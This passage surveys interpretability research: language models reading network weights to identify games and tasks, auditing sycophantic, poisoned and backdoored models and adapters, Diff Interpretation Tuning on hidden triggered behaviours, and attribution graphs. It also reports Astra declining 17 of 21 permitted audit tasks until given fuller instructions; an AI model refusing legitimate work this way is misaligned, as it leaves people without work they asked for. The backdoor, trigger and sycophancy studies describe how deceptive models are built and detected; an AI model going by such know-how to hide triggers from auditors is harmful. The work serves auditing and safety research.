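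To test whether Astra reads anything beyond this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games with the same board, channels and actions. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "no-op" action, which normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, trained more briefly, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six, so it was not just remembering what Whac-A-Mole looks like. But it wrongly concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the hitting action.

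In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a piece that moves down the board, past moving hazards, to a moving target on the bottom row. It never reported that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

Astra did best on a game in which the player stays on the middle row and fires up or down at targets. In one of three runs, it argued that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, because those actions have strong, specialised weights even though the player never leaves its row. It correctly concluded, with 64% confidence, that they shoot. In that run Astra inferred what the actions do from the weights, but in the other two it mistook the targets for things to catch. It did not notice in any run that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

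Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading a game network mostly means reading its input layer. They point out that an audit would need to catch the kind of thing Astra missed, because someone can know where the moles appear without knowing what the network does about them.

Language models do far better when a network contains a short, explicit program. Astra can write the weights of a Breakout player directly, and one such network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero. The team asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately to translate this network into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were instructed not to run the network. Each one's program makes the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so it fully passes the explanation and prediction tests.

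But that success is weak evidence about trained networks. The nonzero weights in Astra's network have a median size of 10 and reach 1,000, so its neurons behave like switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08.

### Answers that follow expectations

Kundu trained networks to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name each game from the printed weights. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts: five out of five each for Pong and Freeway, four for Breakout and none for Ms. Pac-Man.

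Claude relied partly on reading the weights and partly on recall. The bytes it singled out as important closely matched those with the largest first-layer weights. It often used published maps of Atari memory, recalled from memory, to explain what the bytes meant. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the bytes that stood out but remembered no map that fitted them.

In other tests, Claude relied more on what it expected from a network's shape than on the evidence in its weights. Kundu trained networks on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and padded all of them with unused inputs and extra actions so that their shape would not reveal the task. The padded shape, with 8 inputs and 4 actions, happened to be the normal shape for LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used 10 inputs and 5 actions instead, Claude named a different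 benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts.

In the second version, all seven answers that mentioned unused inputs were right, and all 21 that didn't were wrong. An unused input receives no training signal, so its weights should still show their starting pattern, which is also what makes the game heatmaps readable. In one of the correct answers, Claude counted six inputs whose weights no longer showed that pattern and identified Acrobot, which has six inputs. So the weights contained the information needed, but Claude usually settled for a quick answer based on the shape.

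The image generators and small language models gave similar results. Claude described handwritten digits in 11 of 21 attempts on generators of circles, squares and triangles, including all seven on circles. When asked to name a language model's training language, it said "English" in all 15 attempts, although Kundu had trained only one of the three models on English. Claude measured about 75 to 100 directions for characters in the Python model and 26 to 38 in the other two. These values were a useful clue, but Claude interpreted all of them as English.

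In the same 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads always included the one Kundu had measured by running the full model. On two of the three models, the list usually included extra heads. Copying has a definite signature in the products of weight matrices, whereas a language is much harder to recognise without the embeddings. Kundu doesn't rank Claude against Astra because the two studies used different networks.

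Claude recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as controls, rather than inventing a purpose for them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an exploratory test without tools, describes the model as using "local arithmetic plus priors" rather than tracing how signals flow through the weights. This description also fits most of Kundu's results.

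### Which model is the sycophant?

For the test that Astra failed, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, a small model from Google, on questions that included a hesitant suggestion from the user. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. The sycophantic models agreed with the user every time, while the others accepted a wrong suggestion 16% to 23% of the time.

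Claude could do calculations on both models' weights in Python but could not run either model. It picked the sycophant in 6 of 6 runs, while Astra did so in 0 of 4. Claude calculated how strongly each attention head copies the answer labels (A to D, or 1 to 4) compared with random tokens. In one model of each pair, heads in the later layers copied labels much more strongly, and Claude reasoned that a model would need this stronger copying to repeat the user's letter.

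Kundu lists several reasons for caution about this result. He gave Claude the embedding matrix, which the calculation requires, and it is unclear whether Astra had it. Both attempts on each pair named the same head, so there were effectively only three independent tests, and random guessing would pass all three one time in eight. The fault, repeating a label, was also unusually easy to see in the weights because it is exactly what a head's output-value table measures. Flattery in ordinary prose would likely be harder to see because it has no fixed vocabulary.

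From the weights alone, Claude recognised the right model, but its explanation is unconfirmed. When Kundu let it look at attention patterns, it named heads that attend to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model, which he confirmed on 200 new prompts. The heads it had named from the weights alone failed this test in all six runs. Claude's explanation could still be right, because it was about what those heads copy rather than where they attend, and Kundu did no ablations to check it.

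### Looking for poison

In the sycophancy test, Claude was told which behaviour to look for. Goworek and colleagues set a task closer to a real audit. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that the word SUDO in angle brackets made them produce gibberish. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to identify the poisoned one. It could read and write files but not run code.

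The other two tests used LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one, Astra had to tell malicious personas (a habitual liar and a scammer) from harmless ones (a gloomy, reluctant assistant and one that talks as if to a child). In the other, one adapter had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

| Task | Astra | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
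| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious persona adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoored adapter | 13 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | No better than guessing |

Astra did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any run. Its reasons were often wrong even when its choice was right. In the model poisoned throughout training, a few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text had trained embeddings, while their embeddings in the clean model still looked random. Astra decided that these tokens were the trigger. The trained embeddings were more likely a trace of the gibberish, which the team had drawn from the whole vocabulary. An attack that made the model produce ordinary words might well leave no such trace.

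The model poisoned after initial training was harder to distinguish from the clean model because it was the clean model trained a little further, so the differences were small and spread over all the weights. The model poisoned throughout training came from a separate run and differed much more from the clean model.

The adapter result is also weaker than 23 of 32 suggests. With two malicious and two harmless personas, there are only four possible pairs, so the 32 cases reuse the same four adapters. Astra relied on rules of thumb, for example that harmless adapters tend to make their largest changes in later attention layers, and such rules could fail on other adapters. Astra also always knew that exactly one adapter in each pair was malicious, so the tests don't measure how often it would flag a harmless adapter as malicious.

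A statistical tool may be the better choice for simply detecting backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 numbers per adapter, and it sorted all their test adapters correctly. However, it needed hundreds of labelled examples, and their adapters and backdoors differed from those in Astra's tests. Astra couldn't explain what the adapters do, which is what one would hope a language model could add.

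### Is it the weights or the computation?

A language model with Python can do more with a set of weights than one that only sees them printed. It can also learn a lot by running the network, without looking at the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) separated these possibilities.

They trained small networks to predict whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month, and they planted an artificial relationship in most of the data. One was an interaction between two laboratory values, l₅ and l₈, which added

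1.6 σ(l₅)σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x−5)))

to the log-odds of death. Since σ is close to 0 below 5 and close to 1 above it, the risk rises only when both values are high. Astra had to write a simple formula that imitates the network. It passed if the planted effect appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its strength in the network.

| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
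|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

(A dash means that Liu and Yang did not test the combination.) Astra did just as well in the last column, where it could get the network's prediction on any input but could not see any of its weights. Across all network sizes, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs in which it had a calculator, and it never reported a relationship in the 21 runs on networks with no planted relationship.

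Without tools, Astra wrote that it couldn't do the calculations it had planned for the larger networks. Instead, it worked out how the prediction changes around one average patient and applied those slopes to everyone. The interaction shows why this fails. When both laboratory values are 5, the formula above rises by 0.4 per unit of l₅. Extending that slope from 5 to 10 adds 2 to the log-odds, but the true increase is only 0.4 because l₈ is still in the middle of its range. A formula made only of straight lines also has no interaction, so the planted effect disappears.

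An AI model can read the weights of some small networks. Liu and Yang took two 105-weight networks, reordered the hidden neurons and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes every weight but not the function. Astra still found the same relationships at nearly the same strength, so it had identified what the networks compute instead of matching a pattern of numbers.

To test auditing, Liu and Yang then lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home and nobody records the death. The resulting network gave this group odds of death about 80% too low. With a calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and placed the age limit almost exactly. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct data. A simple script that tried combinations of patient characteristics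 found the group in under a second. However, it put the age limit at 70, and Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what sort of group to look for.

The instructions affected the results almost as much as the tools did. Without a calculator and with only a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose a defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. Some reported failures to read weights may therefore have occurred because the model did not attempt the task.

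Repairing the network does require its weights, and Astra did worst at this. It was asked to raise the group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing other patients'. At one point it added 0.8 for every patient, which limits the largest error but doesn't confine the change to the group. When given a calculator and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's log-odds by almost 1.5 but changed other patients' by about 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better.

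Weights may still be useful for auditing larger models, despite these results. The clinical networks have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen queries reveal most of what they do. A language model with a secret trigger behaves normally on almost every prompt, and nobody can try all the prompts. Weights are most attractive for finding that kind of fault, but this study didn't include it, and Astra failed to describe it in the Turing audits. The number of queries allowed also matters. Liu and Yang discuss a study by Nusrat and Nusrat on small radiotherapy-planning networks, in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better with weights than with a limited number of queries and no calculator.

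### Training a model to read weights

Researchers can train a general-purpose model to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) uses Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. An added component converts the weights of a small target transformer into tokens, which Qwen receives along with a question in plain language. The long-term aim is to answer safety questions, such as whether the target has a backdoor, but the first phase only tests whether Qwen can identify what the target computes. Each training step uses a new target, so Qwen can't pass by memorising one set of weights.

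Qwen's accuracy at first stuck at exactly 45% because it relied on a shortcut in the input tokens and never learned to process the weight matrices. After the team split the computation into steps and trained Qwen on them in stages, accuracy on new transformers reached 99.0%. The paper concludes that the difficulty is in chaining the operations together rather than in access to the weights, much as Liu and Yang found with their calculator.

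A score of 99% on simulating the target transformer shows that the reader uses the weights, but an ordinary computer can run the transformer and get the right output every time. The reader would matter for interpretability if it could also answer questions that running the transformer does not answer directly.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which instead uses the fine-tuned model itself as the reader. DIT trains a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe how its fine-tuning changed it.

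The training data are thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known answer. If Mᵢ is the i-th copy, yᵢ the right answer for it and q a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", training adjusts a single shared adapter A to minimise the average of

−log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A)

over all the copies. Here Mᵢ + A is the copy with the adapter added, and P is the probability it gives to the answer. The copies change while A stays the same, so A can't simply store one answer and has to make use of whatever is different about each copy.

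Different pairs of matrices B and A can have the same product BA, so a program that reads raw adapter files would first have to convert each adapter to a standard form, for example by taking the singular value decomposition of BA. DIT doesn't need this step, because only the product affects how the model behaves.

### Hidden topics and headlines

In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one changes to a model. Each change made the model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the reading adapter on 4,660 of these changes and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in the training data. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth.

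On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model directly, without the reading adapter, scored 1.21, and asking it 20 ordinary questions and having another model guess the topic scored 1.38. DIT did about as well as someone who knew the secret code and could use it in all 20 questions. It also kept most of its accuracy with a kind of trigger that was not in its training, an invisible character at the start of the message (4.66) or at a random place in it (4.58).

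In the second experiment, the team fine-tuned each copy on 100 news stories that shared one headline, without showing it the headline. They trained a new reading adapter to produce the headline, which is more detailed than a topic. The average score was 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B.

These scores are much better than those of the general-purpose models in the Turing audits. But the task was easier, because Goel and colleagues had trained each adapter on thousands of changes of the kind it was tested on. When they tested the topic adapter on the news models, its average score fell to 1.25 on Qwen3-4B, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Both scores are barely better than those from asking the model directly. The researchers suspect that larger and more varied training data would help, but they haven't shown it.

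It is also unclear whether DIT reads weights. The fine-tuned model has to run to answer the question, so the reading adapter may be responding to unusual activations that the weight change causes even without the trigger. Goel and colleagues leave this open. If the adapter is responding to activations, DIT is closer to model diffing, in which researchers compare the internal features of the original and fine-tuned models. Model diffing gives a more detailed account of what changed, but someone has to interpret the features, whereas DIT answers in a sentence. The distinction between weights and activations may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what an adapter does, but it does matter to an auditor who doesn't want to run a suspicious model.

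### Why the trigger is so hard to find

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. The adapters got all 100 test cases wrong for each of five models. The code had three random digits, so a guess would be right one time in 1,000, and getting none right in 500 attempts is no worse than guessing.

Goel and colleagues suggest a reason, which they call partly speculation. A program could be written to print "yes" if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored string. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impractically long.

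With a rank-one change, which adds u(v·x) to a matrix's output, the effect is also easier to read than the trigger. In a late layer, u is close to the model's output, so projecting it onto the vocabulary may reveal the words it promotes. But x is what the earlier layers computed from the prompt, so getting from v to the trigger means working backwards through those layers to find a text that they turn into a vector along v. This would also explain why the probe for poisoned adapters found "HACK" tokens but no trigger.

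### Sorting changes and describing them

Most of the successes so far have been on questions that somebody had already narrowed down. Kundu asked which of two models was sycophantic, the Turing team asked which was poisoned, and Goel and colleagues asked for a topic or a headline. A reader can answer such questions by finding one feature that separates the options, even if it cannot describe how the model behaves. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is, needs the reader to describe behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

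Liu and Yang's audit comes closest to this, since Astra chose its own point of comparison and designed its own search, although the prompt told it to look for groups of patients with distorted risks. Their more open reading task shows another difficulty. On networks with nothing planted in them, Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. The networks did contain small irregularities of about the size it gave, left over from training. Some even appeared in all three networks that Liu and Yang had trained on different resamples of the same data, so agreement between networks doesn't prove that a relationship is real. An accurate reader of a large language model could produce a very long list of this kind, and someone would still have to decide which entries matter.

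## What do attribution methods reveal about a computation?

Attribution methods don't try to list everything a model's weights contain. They start from a single output and work back to what produced it. If a model answers "Austin", one can divide the credit among

- the words in the prompt;
- the heads, neurons or features inside the model;
- the texts in the training data.

Most methods for the first two use gradients, experiments that change one thing at a time, or both. Very small functions are enough to show how gradients and these experiments can disagree.

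### Three ways to divide the credit

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which an output f changes when an input xᵢ changes slightly. Gradient times input, a simple attribution method, assigns each input a share equal to xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a language model, the inputs are the entries of the token embeddings, so a token's share is the sum of its entries' shares.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as all zeros. The share of input i is

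(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

These shares always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Patching replaces a value with one from another run. It needs no gradients and works on inputs as well as activations.

The table shows all three applied to two functions at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where both functions equal 1. The baseline is (0, 0), where both equal 0.

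| Method | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Drop when one input becomes 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Drop when both become 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU function needs both inputs, so removing either one reduces the output to zero. Gradient times input gives the inputs attributions that add up to 2, twice the actual output. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 because, along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the function is flat for the first half and has a gradient of 1 with respect to each input for the second.

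The min function needs only one of its inputs. Patching either input alone has no effect, but patching both produces the entire output, as with a model's backup parts. Integrated gradients credits both inputs, but it gives the same result for the two functions, so it can't distinguish "both are necessary" from "either is enough".

If we patch in the opposite direction, starting from (0, 0) and setting one input to 1, the ReLU function stays at 0 and the min function rises to 1. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of these patterns.

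Activation patching takes a separate run for every part tested, which is slow for a model with millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a part's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the other one, and m is the output of interest, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all parts together. When a′ = 0, it equals gradient times input with the sign reversed. The estimate is exact if m is linear between a and a′, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, the gradient of min(1, x) at x = 2 is 0, so the estimated effect of changing x to 0 is zero, but the output drops from 1 to 0. The gradients in attribution-based parameter decomposition failed on attention heads for the same reason.

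A test of faithfulness doesn't always show which attribution method to believe. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares gradients, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, on networks that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the location with the highest gradient attribution changed the network's decision in about half the steps. Averaged over six networks, the three methods scored within two percentage points of each other on this test, yet they highlighted different things. Each method found something that affected the network's decisions, but the test didn't show how the network used it.

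### Drawing an attribution graph

Assigning shares of an output to words or neurons doesn't show the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents Anthropic's method for drawing those steps as an attribution graph. Most nodes in the graph are features, and each edge is the influence of one node on another. The method's core calculation comes from earlier work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda on transcoders, which imitate MLP layers.

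The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If x(k) is the residual vector at layer k, the feature activations there are

a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) x(k))

where JumpReLU replaces anything below a threshold with zero. The transcoder's imitation of the MLP output at layer l is the sum of W_dec(k→l) a(k) over all layers k up to l. Training reduces the squared error of this imitation and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million, 88 and 11.5%.

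Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team kept only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This removes the easy cases, so the match on ordinary text could well be higher. Still, small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

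To explain a particular prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. They also freeze the attention shares and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on this prompt because these corrections force it to, so the match doesn't show that it would behave like the original on other prompts.

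Freezing makes everything between two features linear. An edge from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the activation of s on this prompt and w adds up every route from the vectors that s writes to the vector that t reads, whether directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input before the threshold. If that total is 5, the graph might divide it into 4 from features for "Dallas", 2 from an error node and −1 from something else.

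Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the algorithm next prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edge weights, scales the weights into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiplies them along every path to the output. If a feature supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies half of the input to the output, that path gives the first feature an influence of 0.2. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

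The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the team suppresses or boosts a group of features in that model and checks whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Austin and the starving rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In its graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model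 uses the intermediate "Texas" step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the change to "Sacramento".

One well-known attribution graph traces how a model completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are already active on the newline between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second. The researchers had expected the model to find the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the newline made other rhymes such as "habit" more likely and changed the wording leading up to the rhyme. Adding a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, could make the line end in "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

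Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, describes this as Claude choosing the last word and then working out a sentence that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some words.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run these experiments on Haiku, so in *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a much simpler method to look for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activation at a single token. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight",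 it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". For most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

The new ending alone is weak evidence of planning. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line may only change which sound the model tries to match, and the model could still choose the word at the last moment. The change in the middle of the line is stronger evidence. In a separate test without steering, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had been leading towards it. This supports the general claim about planning but doesn't test the particular features and edges in the Haiku graph.

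Lindsey and colleagues say that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples show that a mechanism exists in some context, but not how common it is.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key operation, in which an induction head finds the position after the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues regard this as a step backwards from what researchers could already explain in two-layer models. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces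 the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

Error nodes are another gap, because they influence other nodes but nothing in the graph explains them. When the team scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words.

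A graph also shows only active features, but sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and these are suppressed by features for familiar people. To explain why the model answers a question it should have declined, one has to know what kept the first group inactive. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, a researcher would not know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to examine.

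### Virtual weights

The edges in an attribution graph depend on the prompt because they include the activations and the frozen attention shares. But the edge between two features also includes a virtual weight, which depends only on the transcoder's weights and is the same for every prompt. It is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vectors, summed over the layers in between, with the second feature's encoder vector. On a given prompt, the direct part of the edge is this weight times the first feature's activation, and the rest goes through attention heads.

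One might hope to read the virtual weights as a wiring diagram that applies to every prompt. In practice, interference gets in the way, as it does with neurons. Many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game had no clear relation to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights using data on which features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, the adjusted weight is

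V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over many texts. The factor after V is roughly the usual strength of feature i when feature j is active. A weight of 0.5 between two features that never occur together becomes 0, and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.2 if feature i averages 20 whenever feature j is on.

Many more of the adjusted connections make sense, but they depend heavily on the data, and some virtual weights close to zero rank among the most important. The adjustment also hides suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is 0, the same as for features with no connection.

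Virtual weights are easiest to read on a narrow task. On sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, and most connections between them were interpretable. Features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feed features for "answer ends in 5", while other features estimate the size of the answer. Tests on 36 + 59 mostly agreed with this reading. When the team suppressed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

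These weights all belong to the transcoder, which was trained to fit Haiku's activations. They describe Haiku's own weights only to the extent that the transcoder works the same way Haiku does. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs over parameter components avoid this problem because the components add up to the model's actual weight matrices.

### Do the graphs match the model?

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the results of experiments on the original model. For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with the effect of ablating the first on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fair guide to which effects are large. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and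 a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences accumulated, so the predictions were much worse many layers later, and the sizes of the effects lost more accuracy than their directions.

Such tests need to be run on the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, points out that an experiment on the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition, since the graph describes that model. Some of Anthropic's experiments have a milder version of this problem. Their usual technique holds the layers in the intervention range at fixed values, so certain effects on features in that range have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

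Researchers can also test the method on a computation they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already identified neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a boundary that depends on the starting year. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which reached 59% token accuracy, and examined the most influential features in the graph for 1711.

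Many of these features concerned large numbers or dates, but few compared one year with another. The top feature for the answer 18 favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was exactly 11. One feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, and one of the more influential features promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

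Crude and narrow features could still combine to make a proper comparison, and choosing them from a single prompt probably favoured ones specific to 1711. Goodfire considers the result a successful replication because the method found relevant features with little manual work. It is a weaker success by the explanation test, because the team did not test whether the features together account for the behaviour, and someone with only this graph would be unlikely to work out the simpler rule that the neurons follow.

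The structure of cross-layer transcoders may encourage such mismatches. Suppose that a neuron in layer 1 detects Dallas, and a neuron in layer 2 activates whenever the first one does. A cross-layer transcoder can imitate both with a single feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to both layers. The penalty for active features then applies once instead of twice. The transcoder still predicts the outputs correctly, but it omits the step from the first neuron to the second.

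*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 critique, uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent how a model computes its output. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, which common sparsity penalties favour. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes produced very different circuits for the same behaviour.

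Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the same trade-off between readability and faithfulness. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow, which the researchers count as an advantage, but they acknowledge that the collapse is unfaithful if the original model works in stages. A short path is therefore poor evidence that a graph correctly describes the model's computation.

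Clear feature labels are not good evidence about a model's computation either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description identified other text that did so. In many settings, particularly for the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, though the random copies could not predict text. A control in which the same word got a new random embedding each time it appeared scored close to chance.

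The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so many features respond to a single word and are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues could tell the models apart by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but not in random ones. They recommend using random models as a routine control. Their result weakens any claim about a feature that rests only on the feature's label. The Sacramento experiment is less vulnerable to this objection, because a random network has not learned any capital cities that could be swapped.

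### An exact linear map for one prompt

Attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation and replace the MLPs with a transcoder. Another approach also freezes the nonlinear parts of the MLPs. After running the model on a prompt, one treats every attention share, normalisation factor and neuron's gating factor as a constant and differentiates the output with respect to the token embeddings. If the model has no bias terms, the output is exactly the sum of the token embeddings, each multiplied by its own matrix. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), James Golden computed these matrices for several open models and inspected them by projecting their singular vectors onto the vocabulary.

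The frozen map, which holds parts of the computation fixed at their values for one prompt, needs no trained replacement model and leaves no error nodes. However, it is exact only for that prompt and does not predict what happens if the prompt changes. For example, freezing the first factor of f(x) = x · x at x = 3 gives the map 3x, which has the correct value of 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1 the map gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61, because the function grows twice as fast as the map near x = 3. The ordinary gradient describes how the output responds to small changes like this one, while the frozen map accounts for the output as a sum.

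### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses ordinary gradients and averages them over many prompts. It appeared in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. For each layer l, they compute

J(l) = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

where h(l, t) is the residual vector at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final residual vector at the same or a later position. The average covers positions t and t′ and a thousand prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, which translates a small change at that layer into its average effect at the end of the model. To read an activation h, they compute

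softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

and list the highest-scoring tokens, which are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

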